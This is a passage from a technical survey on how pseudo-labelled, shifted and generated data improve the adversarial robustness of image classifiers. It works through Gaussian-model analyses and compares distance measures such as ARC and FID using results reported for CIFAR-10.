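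Rychener and colleagues tested their method on investment portfolios in three regions, using a few months of returns from the target region and five months from another. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. With five months of US returns, a single ball around the US data gave a ratio of 0.101, and adding European data raised it to 0.113. With five months of Pacific returns, adding European data lowered the ratio from 0.059 to 0.039. They conclude that the method helps when the markets are similar and that otherwise using the target data alone is better.

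The results don't fit that explanation very well. Pacific data improved the European portfolios at all four sample sizes, but European data made the Pacific ones worse at all four. The distance between two distributions is the same in both directions, so it can't account for the difference. The choice of radii may have contributed to the losses. In this experiment the two radii added up to at most 1.02 times the distance between the samples, so the balls barely overlapped. The only way to ignore the other region's data was to shrink the target ball to a radius of zero, which also removed the protection against sampling error. Selvi and colleagues let the proxy radius grow freely, so cross-validation could drop the proxy and keep the ball around the real sample.

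## Why imperfect proxy data can still improve robustness

A bound on the distance between $D$ and $\tilde D$ limits how much robustness a given classifier can lose on real data. It doesn't explain why adding proxy data makes classifiers more robust, because that depends on which classifier training produces. We can calculate this classifier in a few simple models, where some distant proxies are almost as useful as real data and a few are more useful.

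### Two Gaussian classes

Most of these calculations use the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $x=y\mu+\sigma z$, where $\mu$ is a $d$-dimensional vector and $z$ is standard normal noise. A linear classifier predicts $\mathrm{sign}(\theta\cdot x)$, so it is correct when the score $y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive.

As with logistic regression, the best $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers this score by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$, or $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Before the attack, the score is normally distributed with mean $\mu\cdot\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|_2$. The robust error is therefore

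$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the clean error. Doubling all the weights changes nothing, so only the direction of $\theta$ matters.

Carmon and colleagues analyse a simple learning rule that sets $\theta$ to the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ labelled samples. This average equals $\mu$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, $\sigma=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. The ideal weights, $\theta=\mu$, make almost no errors even under attack. With a single labelled sample, the rule reaches about 84% clean accuracy but only 16% robust accuracy.

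### Pseudo-labels from a weak classifier

A classifier with 84% clean accuracy is still good enough to label new inputs. In self-training, it assigns pseudo-labels to $m$ unlabelled samples, and the same averaging rule then produces the final classifier from the samples and their pseudo-labels.

Samples with wrong pseudo-labels contribute $-\mu$ to the average instead of $\mu$. If a fraction $a$ of the pseudo-labels is right, the signal becomes $\gamma\mu$ with $\gamma=2a-1$, so wrong labels shrink the signal without changing its direction. The noise is $\sigma/\sqrt m$. Since only the direction of the average matters, $m$ pseudo-labelled samples are about as useful as $\gamma^2m$ correctly labelled ones. With 84% of labels right, $\gamma^2$ is about 0.46, and 100 unlabelled samples raise robust accuracy from 16% to over 99.9%.

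The pseudo-labels do introduce one bias, which pulls the average towards the labeller's own weights. The labeller is more likely to call an input positive if the input's noise happens to point along those weights. This affects only one direction out of 10,000, and in the example the pull has length 5, compared with 68 for the signal.

Carmon and colleagues prove the general result for a model scaled so that $n_0$ labelled samples give a clean error of at most one third. Reducing the robust error to 0.1% takes about $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many labelled samples. The original $n_0$ labelled samples are also enough when combined with $288\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many unlabelled ones. The second constant is larger mostly because the proof conservatively assumes only that $\gamma$ is at least $1/6$. So in this model, the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabelled.

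The pseudo-labelled data count as a proxy because some labels are wrong. In the example, their cwd from the real distribution is at least 0.3 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which exceeds the attacker's budget. The bound on average robustness limits differences in both directions, so a large cwd also allows the final classifier to be more robust on real data than on its training distribution. That happens here because the wrong labels count as errors on the training distribution.

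Some unlabelled samples may belong to neither class. If only a fraction $\alpha$ is relevant and the rest is noise, the signal shrinks by a further factor of $\alpha$, so the total number of samples has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues still found noticeable gains when half the added images were random. They also found that 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels plus 500,000 unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy than all 50,000 labelled images alone.

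### Data from a shifted distribution

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, let the unlabelled data come from a distribution with different class means. Write $\mu_1,\mu_2$ for the real means and $\tilde\mu_1,\tilde\mu_2$ for the proxy means. They measure the shift relative to the separation of the proxy classes:

$$s=\frac{\max_{i=1,2}\|\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}.$$

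If $s$ is below some constant no larger than $1/4$, a fixed number of labelled samples and about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\log d$ unlabelled samples reduce the robust error to 1% in high dimensions. The theorem also requires that neither proxy class is too rare, that the classes are about $\sqrt d$ apart, and that the noise is at most of order $d^{1/4}$ and not too heavy-tailed.

When the classes are centred at $\pm\mu$ and $\pm\tilde\mu$, the proxy mean points within 30 degrees of the real one if $s<1/4$. Unlimited proxy data then give a classifier whose direction is wrong by at most 30 degrees, which does little harm when the classes are far apart.

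When the classes are well separated, a small Wasserstein distance between corresponding classes (cwd) guarantees a small $s$. A proxy can still be useful without this guarantee. In the 10,000-dimensional example, reversing the sign of 500 coordinates of the proxy mean gives a cwd of 2, which makes the bound vacuous, and an $s$ of about 0.22. With unlimited, correctly labelled proxy data, the learned classifier still has an average $\ell_\infty$ robustness of about 0.9 on real data, compared with about 1 on the proxy, and it makes practically no errors on real data at a budget of 0.25.

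The bound is this loose because it must hold for every classifier, including one that uses only the 500 reversed coordinates. That classifier is about 99% accurate on the proxy and 1% accurate on real data, but averaging over all coordinates never produces it.

Larger shifts can lead to high robust error. Deng and colleagues show that it is at least 49% for the worst proxy with $s\ge1/2$. For example, a proxy mean at right angles to the real one contains no information about the correct direction. Distant proxies can still be useful if they share some structure with the real data. If the classes differ in only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates, and these are the same for both distributions, the unlabelled data can reveal which coordinates matter. The number of labelled samples needed then grows with $\sqrt k$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

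To test shifted image data, Deng and colleagues collected 500,000 pictures in a few hours by entering CIFAR-10 keywords into a search engine. The predictions of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 matched the keyword labels only 68% of the time. Adding these pictures to the training data gave 58.8% robust accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for an earlier method without extra data. Carmon and colleagues had reached 62.5% with the same number of more carefully selected images. On SVHN, the gain from extra digit images shrank as Deng and colleagues added more noise to them.

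### Proxy classes that beat real ones

The averaging rule doesn't always produce the best classifier, even when trained on real data. If all the weights are non-negative, the numerator in the robust error is $(\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf 1)\cdot\theta$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. So if every coordinate of $\mu$ is at least $\varepsilon$, the best direction is $\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf 1$ rather than $\mu$.

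Suppose the real mean is 3 in one coordinate and 1 in sixteen others, with $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Training on unlimited real data gives $\theta=\mu$, with a robust error of 11.5%. The attacker can cancel the signal in the sixteen weak coordinates, so using them only adds noise under attack. If the proxy classes instead have mean 2 in the strong coordinate and 0 in the others, training on unlimited proxy data with correct labels gives a rule that ignores the weak coordinates. Its robust error on real data is 2.3%, while the clean error rises from almost zero to 0.13%.

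This proxy is the real distribution after an attacker has moved every input towards the other class by the full budget. Training on it with an ordinary rule therefore has the effect of adversarial training. Adversarial training on unlimited real data would find the same direction, so this advantage of shifted data may well disappear in practice.

Deng and colleagues use a different example to show that shifted data can be better, in which every coordinate of the real mean is $2\varepsilon$ and every coordinate of the proxy mean is $\varepsilon$. They prove that the shifted data do at least as well when there are many dimensions and samples. The two means point in the same direction, so by the formula above the limiting robust errors are equal. With fewer samples, the proxy should do worse because its classes are closer together relative to the noise. The example also has $s=1/2$, which is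 in the range where the worst proxy is useless, so we can't tell from $s$ alone which proxies will help.

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, found that moving the synthetic classes further apart improves robustness. They proved that the best synthetic means have the form $c(\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf 1)$ and that a larger $c$ gives a lower robust error. They also simulated synthetic classes with means $\pm c\mu$, where all coordinates of $\mu$ were equal. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy at two sample sizes, which were 10 and 100 for the real data.

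| Training data | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 68.4 | 82.4 |
| Synthetic, $c=0.5$ | 46.1 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic, $c=1$ | 65.6 | 82.4 |
| Synthetic, $c=1.5$ | 76.0 | 83.4 |

The proxies with $c=0.5$ and $c=1.5$ are equally far from the real data, since their means have moved by the same distance in opposite directions. One did much worse than real data and the other did better, so the cwd can't rank proxies by how useful they are.

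Separating the classes helps mainly by reducing the number of samples needed. With correct labels, multiplying the mean by $c$ has the same effect on the learned direction as using $c^2$ times as many samples. Wider separation also makes the pseudo-labels more accurate. With unlimited data, all three values of $c$ give almost the same direction, and the table shows the differences shrinking as the number of samples grows.

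In the 10,000-dimensional example with $c=1.5$, the proxy is a better source of training data than the real distribution, even though the ideal classifier's robustness on the two differs by as much as the cwd bound permits. Its average $\ell_\infty$ robustness is 1.5 on the proxy and 1 on real data, and the cwd is exactly 0.5.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit for images by steering a diffusion model towards samples that are easier to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, steering changed AutoAttack accuracy by $-0.1$ to $+0.7$ points compared with unsteered images. Adding either kind of image raised AutoAttack accuracy by 6 to 10 points, so the extra separation explains little of the total gain.

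### What a generator can add

The unlabelled samples in these examples add new observations, but samples from a generator fitted to the classifier's own training set do not. Suppose the generator estimates the class mean by averaging the labelled samples, then draws unlimited new samples around that estimate. Averaging the new samples only recovers the same estimate, so the classifier does not improve.

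The result changes if the generator's design adds new information through a correct assumption. For example, if the design assumes that all coordinates of $\mu$ are equal, the generator can average over the coordinates as well. In the 10,000-dimensional example, one labelled sample is then almost certainly enough to identify the right direction, and a classifier trained on the generated data becomes highly robust.

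In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng show why such assumptions can matter more with attacks than without them. They study the two-stage procedure used in practice, where a model trained without attacks labels extra data for adversarial training. In linear regression without attacks, the best weights $\theta_0$ are determined only by how the output depends on the input. Fitting a model to unlimited pseudo-labelled data then reproduces the labeller, so the second stage adds nothing.

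Under an $\ell_2$ attack, for normally distributed inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights are

$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\delta\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0,$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number that depends on the attack. In a direction where the inputs have variance $v$, this multiplies the weight by $v/(v+\delta)$. With $\delta=1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%. The best robust model therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs, which unlabelled data can reveal. They can't remove the error in $\theta_0$, and Xing and colleagues prove that this error still limits how good any robust model can be.

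They also give an example of a generator fitted to the same labelled data. The generator assumes that features far apart in a known order are nearly uncorrelated, which lets it estimate $\Sigma$ more accurately than the raw sample would. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use this assumption. Image generators may help for a similar reason, since their architecture favours certain kinds of structure, but nobody has shown that this is why they help.

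### When the second stage helps

Xing and colleagues divide the excess loss under attack into three terms. The first comes from errors in the labeller. The second comes from the generator, through errors in the distribution of the extra inputs and from having a finite sample. The third is a cross term between the first two.

With unlimited inputs from the right distribution, the excess loss due to the generator vanishes. For $\varepsilon>0$, the remaining excess loss, which comes from the labels, is lower than that of adversarial training on the labelled data alone, and the advantage grows with the strength of the attack. A poor generator can still help if it adds only a few samples, because the reduction in random error can outweigh the bias. If the generated data is given the best weight, a larger generated sample is never worse.

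One experiment used 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to train networks to tell aeroplanes from cars. Half of the unlabelled images showed aeroplanes or cars, and the other half came from other classes. When labelled and unlabelled images had equal weight, robust accuracy was 76.1% with 2,000 unlabelled images, lower than the 78.5% with 200. Giving the 2,000 unlabelled images the best fixed weight raised robust accuracy from 76.1% to 79.6%. With 18,000 unlabelled images, the best weight made less difference, raising robust accuracy from 86.2% to 87.5%.

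Xing (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, studied the case where the number of features $d$ grows in proportion to the number of labelled samples. The second stage of the method uses only pseudo-labelled data, in unlimited supply. In simulations with 100 labelled samples, the method did better than adversarial training on the labelled data alone once $d$ was large enough relative to the number of labelled samples.

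In this model all features are independent and have the same variance, so the second stage divides the labeller's weights by a constant. This reduces the squared error under attack but doesn't change a linear classifier's decisions. The results therefore don't explain gains in classification unless the features differ in variance or are correlated.

Xing also found that the most accurate labeller isn't always the best one. In another simulation, a near-zero penalty on large weights gave the best clean predictions, but the full procedure worked best with a penalty of about 1 at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and about 3 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

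### Three sufficient conditions

Gowal and colleagues ask when a classifier with unlimited capacity, trained to the optimum on generated images, is as robust on real images as possible. They call an image realistic if it could occur in the real distribution, and they give three conditions, which had appeared in a looser form in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*:

1. The labeller is right on every realistic image.
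2. The generator never produces an image that is within the attacker's budget of a realistic one but gets a different label from the labeller.
3. The generator has some chance of producing images in every region of realistic images, however small.

The proof starts from the fact that a flexible enough classifier can reach zero loss under attack on the generated data if no labels conflict. If that classifier failed on some region of realistic images, it would also fail on the generated images in that region, so its loss couldn't be zero.

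As stated, the conditions aren't quite sufficient. Suppose the only realistic image near 0 is at 0 and has label A, and the generator produces it 1% of the time. The other 99% of generated images are at $1.5\varepsilon$ and have label B. This satisfies the second condition, but the attacker can move either image to any point between $0.5\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The best classifier on the generated data gives these points label B, which leaves the realistic image open to attack. Doubling the distance in the second condition removes this problem.

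None of the conditions requires $\tilde D$ to be close to $D$. Realistic images can be extremely rare as long as the classifier learns from every one of them. The cwd can then be very large even though robust accuracy on real data is as high as possible. For a classifier with limited capacity, Gowal and colleagues replace the last two conditions with the much stronger condition that the generated and real distributions are the same.

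Their experiments suggest that the first condition can be relaxed a lot. Adding generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 58.2% with a labeller that was only 74.5% accurate, and to 60.7% with one that was 95.7% accurate.

One experiment tested the role of coverage by treating the output of a GAN as the real data. The training set was 99% very blurry images and 1% GAN images, and the GAN images covered a varying number of the ten classes. Robust accuracy on new GAN images rose with coverage, and larger networks gained more. With all ten classes covered, the largest network beat the smallest by 17.4 points, which supports the idea that a larger network can make up for a poor generator.

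Results on ImageNet support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Diffusion images raised the robust accuracy of a 50-layer network by only 0.2 points and that of a 152-layer network by 0.9 points. But the larger network gained 2.3 points when trained for half as long, so part of the benefit may have been faster training.

### Blurry images that still help

Gowal and colleagues made the blurry images with a very simple generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They then fitted a normal distribution to these numbers, drew 100,000 samples per class and converted the samples back into images. The results are coloured smears with little recognizable content.

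Mixing these blurry generated images into adversarial training improved robust accuracy at every real-data share from 0.5 to 0.9 and reduced it at shares below 0.5. The largest gain was 0.93 points, at $p=0.8$. Some of that gain could be luck, because ten runs without generated images varied by about 0.39 points and 0.8 was the best of several shares tested.

The blurry images don't meet the third of the three conditions that Gowal and colleagues use to explain the gain. Each image is determined by its class and 200 numbers, so together they fill only a thin slice of the 3,072-dimensional space of images. Almost every photograph lies outside this slice, in a small neighbourhood that the generator cannot reach. The result fits better with Xing and colleagues' finding that small amounts of data from a poor generator can help, since the blurry images helped only when real images made up at least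 half of each batch.

### Assumptions that fail for deep networks

In the Gaussian model as Carmon and colleagues scale it, any sufficiently accurate linear classifier is also robust, so improving ordinary accuracy is enough. Deep networks can be accurate without being robust. When they used the 500,000 extra images for ordinary self-training, the network reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The extra images improved robustness only when combined with robust training, which the averaging rule doesn't include.

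The averaging rule also makes wrong pseudo-labels almost harmless, because they only weaken the signal. But a deep network can memorize individual labels, and its labeller probably makes systematic mistakes, such as confusing certain cats with dogs, that don't cancel out with more data. The small loss from pseudo-labels on SVHN suggests that wrong pseudo-labels do little harm when the labeller is very accurate, but they could matter more on harder tasks.

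The analysis by Xing and colleagues assumes a linear or logistic model that describes the data correctly, and enough labelled samples to put the learned weights close to the best ones. But deep networks usually have far more weights than training images, and many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. When Xing and colleagues turned their theory into a method for choosing $p$ automatically, they had to replace the gradients in their formula with losses because the gradients of deep networks were too unstable. A later paper by Xing, *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, extends the two-stage analysis to two-layer networks. These networks predict about as well as a linear model with a suitable penalty on its weights, so even this extension provides little evidence about what depth adds.

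The conditions of Gowal and colleagues require unlimited capacity, unlimited samples and perfect training, and adversarial training in practice has none of these.

Except in the analysis of irrelevant data, these models also assume that the extra inputs belong to the same classes as the real ones. In *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, Lee and Lee (2022) added images from other data sets to CIFAR-10. They argue that such images can teach a network to ignore features that an attacker can easily change, but can also make it learn features that are irrelevant to the main task. To avoid this, they give images unlike the main data a label that assigns every class equal probability. In a Gaussian model, training on random labels suppresses the easily changed features without teaching the irrelevant ones. On CIFAR-10, the equal-probability labels worked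 better than the true labels for three of the four added data sets, but not for ImageNet, which shares many kinds of object with CIFAR-10.

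## Measuring how close a proxy is to real data

The bounds on robustness transfer depend on the distance between the real and proxy distributions. For images, researchers have only samples from each distribution, and samples mostly give lower bounds on that distance. A guarantee needs an upper bound, which no practical method provides for natural images. Measured distances are therefore more useful for choosing between generators than for guaranteeing robustness.

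### Distances between individual images

Estimating the cwd by computing it between the two samples fails in high dimensions, because a sample of $N$ images with $n$ pixel values approaches its distribution only at a rate of about $N^{-1/n}$.

Sehwag and colleagues used a simpler measure, the average distance from a synthetic CIFAR-10 image to the nearest real one. It was between 9.0 and 10.1 for the seven generators they tried. They don't state the norm, but it is probably $\ell_2$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ distance could not exceed 1 on that scale, and an $\ell_2$ distance of 9 means that pixel values typically differ by about 41/255, which is plausible for two different photographs.

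The estimated cwd is about 18 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, but a perfect generator could give a similar estimate, so the true cwd may be smaller. For example, if we draw 50,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and then draw one more from the same distribution, the new point is about 14 away from a typical earlier point and about 11 away from the nearest one.

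A small nearest-neighbour distance doesn't show that the cwd is small, because many synthetic images can share one real neighbour. If a generator only ever produced one training photograph per class, its nearest-neighbour distance would be zero, but its cwd would be the average distance from those photographs to all the other real images in their classes.

The figure of 9 is a lower bound on the transport distance between the proxy distribution and the real *sample*, because every synthetic image has to move at least as far as its nearest neighbour in that sample. But the classifier will be used on new images from $D$, and 9 is not necessarily a lower bound on the distance between the proxy distribution and $D$.

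Exact calculations on samples have the same weakness. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest possible error under attack for two classes. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can make two inputs from different classes identical if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so any classifier gets at most one of them right. The lowest error in a finite sample is found by matching up as many of these pairs as possible. With 2,000 images from each class, bringing the best possible accuracy down to chance took a much larger $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Bhagoji and colleagues took to mean that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated.

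But this method would also make two random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set look well separated, since an image in one half rarely has a close neighbour in the other. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) replaces each image with a small normal distribution around it, which gives more realistic limits at large budgets. The result then depends on the width of these distributions.

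### Total variation distance

A discriminator, here a network that tells real images from synthetic ones, gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). If half the test images are real, no discriminator's accuracy can exceed $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, and its accuracy on held-out images was 98.3%. The total variation distance is therefore at least about $2\times0.983-1\approx0.97$, close to its maximum of 1. Accuracy was at least 99.6% for the other six generators, all GANs. Even a network with only four convolutional layers reached 97.0% on DDPM.

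Every generator's total variation distance from the real data is so close to the maximum that it is hardly useful for ranking them. These large distances also make the mixture bound nearly useless. At $p=0.4$ and a total variation distance of 0.97, robust accuracy on the mixture and on the real data could differ by as much as 58 percentage points. Yet training on DDPM images alone made a classifier fairly robust on real images. Total variation counts every detectable difference in full, including differences too faint to affect what the image shows.

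Kua and Song estimated much smaller lower bounds from their classifiers' error rates. Each bound is the largest difference, among 36 classifiers, between the error rate on real images and the error rate on about 5,000 new synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, the bounds ranged from 0.03 for their best generator to 0.77 for the variational autoencoder. The bound was 0.06 for flow matching (which learns to turn noise into images along simple paths) and 0.10 for DDPM.

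These estimates are probably far below the true distances. Kua and Song's DDPM produced worse images than the DDPM whose images a ResNet-18 could tell apart from real ones 98.3% of the time, so its total variation distance from the real data is probably also close to 1. We can check the method directly on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. One class makes up 67% of the real images but only a seventh of the synthetic ones, so the true distance is at least 0.52, but the estimates were between 0.21 and 0.40.

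Still, an ordinary classifier's errors may be a better guide than the total variation distance, because they reflect only differences that affect classification. The transformed copies of DermaMNIST images were spread equally over the classes, like the synthetic images, so their total variation distance from the real data was also above 0.5, but adding them improved accuracy.

### Discriminators under attack

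Sehwag and colleagues proposed a measure called ARC, which gives less weight to faint differences by letting an attacker erase them. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a budget $\varepsilon$ and adversarially train a discriminator. The attacker may perturb both real and synthetic images.
2. Measure the discriminator's accuracy under attack on held-out images, half of them real.
3. Repeat with other budgets, training a new discriminator each time. Accuracy falls towards 50% as the budget grows.
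4. Plot accuracy minus 50% against the budget and take the area under the curve.

In symbols,

$$\mathsf{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathsf{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathsf{Racc}^*_\varepsilon$ is the highest accuracy under attack that any discriminator can reach. If the two distributions are close, small perturbations are enough to make their images indistinguishable, and the area is small.

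Testing on held-out images avoids the problem with nearest neighbours. If the generator were perfect, no discriminator could exceed 50% accuracy on held-out images, however far apart the images were.

In the running example, the real points are at $\pm2$ and the proxy points are at $\pm2.5$. A discriminator that separates them at a distance of 2.25 from zero is always right while the attacker's budget is below 0.25. With a larger budget, the attacker can move 2 and 2.5 to the same place, and accuracy drops to 50%. The area is $0.5\times0.25=0.125$, a quarter of the cwd of 0.5.

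In general, Sehwag and colleagues proved that if the class frequencies are equal,

$$\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)\ge4\,\mathsf{ARC}(D,\tilde D).$$

To prove this, pair real and proxy inputs by the optimal transport plan and let $T$ be the distance between partners. If $T\le2\varepsilon$, the attacker can move both partners to the midpoint, where a discriminator must get one of them wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most $\frac12+\frac12\Pr(T>2\varepsilon)$. Subtracting $\frac12$ and integrating over $\varepsilon$ gives

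$$\mathsf{ARC}\le\frac12\int_0^\infty\Pr(T>2\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac14\,\mathbb E[T]=\frac14\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the real and proxy inputs lie uniformly on two spheres with the same centre. If the radii are $r$ and $\tilde r>r$, the optimal transport plan moves every input straight outwards by $\tilde r-r$. The discriminator distinguishes real from proxy inputs perfectly up to a perturbation budget of $(\tilde r-r)/2$ and does no better than chance beyond it.

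Sehwag and colleagues state the equality for any number of classes, as long as each class has its own pair of concentric spheres, but this condition isn't quite enough. Suppose two equally common classes share the same centre. The first has real inputs at radius 1 and proxy inputs at radius 2, and the second has real inputs at radius 2 and proxy inputs at radius 1. Without labels, the real and proxy inputs have the same distribution, so ARC is zero, but the cwd is 1.

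### Why a small ARC guarantees nothing

ARC gives only a lower bound on the cwd, so a small ARC doesn't rule out a large cwd. One reason is that the discriminator isn't given the labels, so a proxy with the right images but the wrong labels has an ARC of zero. Also giving the discriminator the labels would help, and the proof would still hold because the transport plan pairs inputs within classes. In the earlier example with points at $\pm2$ and swapped labels, this change would raise ARC from 0 to 1, and the lower bound would then equal the true cwd of 4.

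ARC can also be too small for reasons unrelated to labels. Suppose there is one class, with real inputs spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 9 and proxy inputs over 1 to 10. The cwd is 1, because the average has to move by 1. But the distributions share nine of their ten points, so even without an attack no discriminator can be right more than 55% of the time. At a budget of 0.5, accuracy falls to 50%. ARC is therefore only 0.025, which gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the cwd.

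In practice the discriminator is a trained network that may be far from optimal, which makes the measured ARC too low. A weak attack makes it too high, so four times the *measured* ARC isn't strictly a lower bound.

Sehwag and colleagues measured an ARC of 0.06 for DDPM and 1.55 for the worst of the seven generators. They apparently count the attack budget in steps of 1/255, because ARC could not exceed 0.25 if the budget were measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. If the unit is 1/255, the bounds on the cwd are 0.24/255 for DDPM and 6.2/255 for the worst generator.

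For DDPM, a better bound is possible if the synthetic images, like those in CIFAR-10, store each value as one of 256 levels. A discriminator can then first round every value to the nearest level, which undoes any attack with a budget below 0.5/255. Its accuracy stays at 98.3% up to that budget, so the true ARC is at least 0.24 and the cwd at least 0.97/255. Adversarial training evidently didn't produce this discriminator, so the measured ARC reflects what a trained network can detect under attack rather than what the best discriminator could.

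Even a cwd of 0.97/255 weakens the guarantee for robust accuracy at a fixed budget. With an extra budget of $t=8/255$ on the proxy, the guarantee subtracts at least 12 percentage points, and the true cwd is probably much larger.

### A test on seven generators

To test whether ARC predicts how well robustness transfers, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each generator and no real images, then measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The clean accuracies in the table come from separate networks trained without attacks.

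The table also shows three older measures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that a network computes from real and synthetic images. The Inception Score rates the quality and variety of the synthetic images alone, and higher is better. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest real image.

| Generator | Source of labels | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ARC | FID | Inception Score | Nearest real image |
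|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Classifier | 53.1 | 94.8 | 0.06 | 3.17 | 9.46 | 9.34 |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 45.0 | 91.2 | 0.32 | 2.92 | 10.24 | 9.42 |
| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 43.5 | 92.3 | 1.09 | 12.96 | 8.34 | 10.10 |
| E2GAN | Classifier | 39.6 | 92.7 | 1.19 | 11.26 | 8.51 | 8.96 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 33.7 | 87.4 | 1.30 | 4.30 | 9.17 | 9.84 |
| NDA | Generator | 33.4 | 84.9 | 1.43 | 12.61 | 8.47 | 9.72 |
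| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 32.4 | 86.7 | 1.55 | 4.61 | 9.16 | 9.73 |

Training on the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images gave a robust accuracy of 48.7%, and training on twenty times as many DDPM images gave 53.1%. Because the datasets differed in size, this doesn't show that a synthetic image is as useful for training as a real one.

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly by robust accuracy. FID and the Inception Score misplaced generators by 1.7 places on average, and the nearest-neighbour distance by 2.0. The last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other, so ARC could have ordered them correctly by luck. Even if we ignore the order of those three, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 840 chance of placing the other four correctly.

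ARC doesn't predict how much robust accuracy differs between generative models, though. It more than triples from StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, while robust accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. It rises by 9% from E2GAN to DiffCrBigGAN, but robust accuracy falls by 5.9 points.

Differences in how the images were labelled complicate the comparison. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce images without labels, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled them with a classifier trained on the real training images and 99.0% accurate on the test set. The other four generators take the class as an input. The three sets with classifier labels gave the three highest clean accuracies, even though two of them have some of the worst FIDs, so part of DDPM's success may be due to the classifier's labels.

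This may also explain much of FID's failure. When two generators have the same source of labels, FID correctly predicts which gives higher robust accuracy in 7 of 9 pairs. When the sources differ, it is right in 6 of 12 pairs, no better than chance. ARC is right in all 21 pairs, although its discriminators don't use the labels.

Classifier labels aren't always better. Wang and colleagues got 63.4% robust accuracy with a newer diffusion model that takes the class as an input, and 62.5% with a version that doesn't, so its images needed pseudo-labels. The two groups of generators may also differ in some other way, such as the variety of their images. Relabelling all seven sets with the same classifier would help show whether the labels explain the difference between the groups.

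Only one of the seven generators, DDPM, is a diffusion model, the type now most used in adversarial training, and ARC seems not to have been tested on newer diffusion models in published work. Such a test might be difficult because discriminators could hardly distinguish DDPM images from real ones even under very small perturbations, which leaves little room to compare better generators.

### FID as a predictor of robustness

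FID fits one normal distribution to the features of the real images and another to those of the synthetic images. It computes the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two with the exact formula for normal distributions. The features usually come from Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. Sehwag and colleagues also tried features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, but this version of FID ranked DiffBigGAN, the least useful generator for robustness, second best.

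FID works better when the generator stays the same and only its settings change. Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in their diffusion model and, for each setting, trained a classifier on a million generated images mixed with real ones.

| Steps | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.4 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.0 |

The best FID and the highest robust accuracy both came at 20 steps. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five repeated runs, so the small differences at the bottom of the table are only slightly larger than chance variation. Training without synthetic images gave 54.4%, so even the five-step images helped.

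Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built FID into a formula for the test loss of adversarially trained networks. For a network with $w$ weights and $m$ synthetic training images, their formula amounts to

$$L=\frac{A}{w^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{b}}{m^{c}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{g},$$

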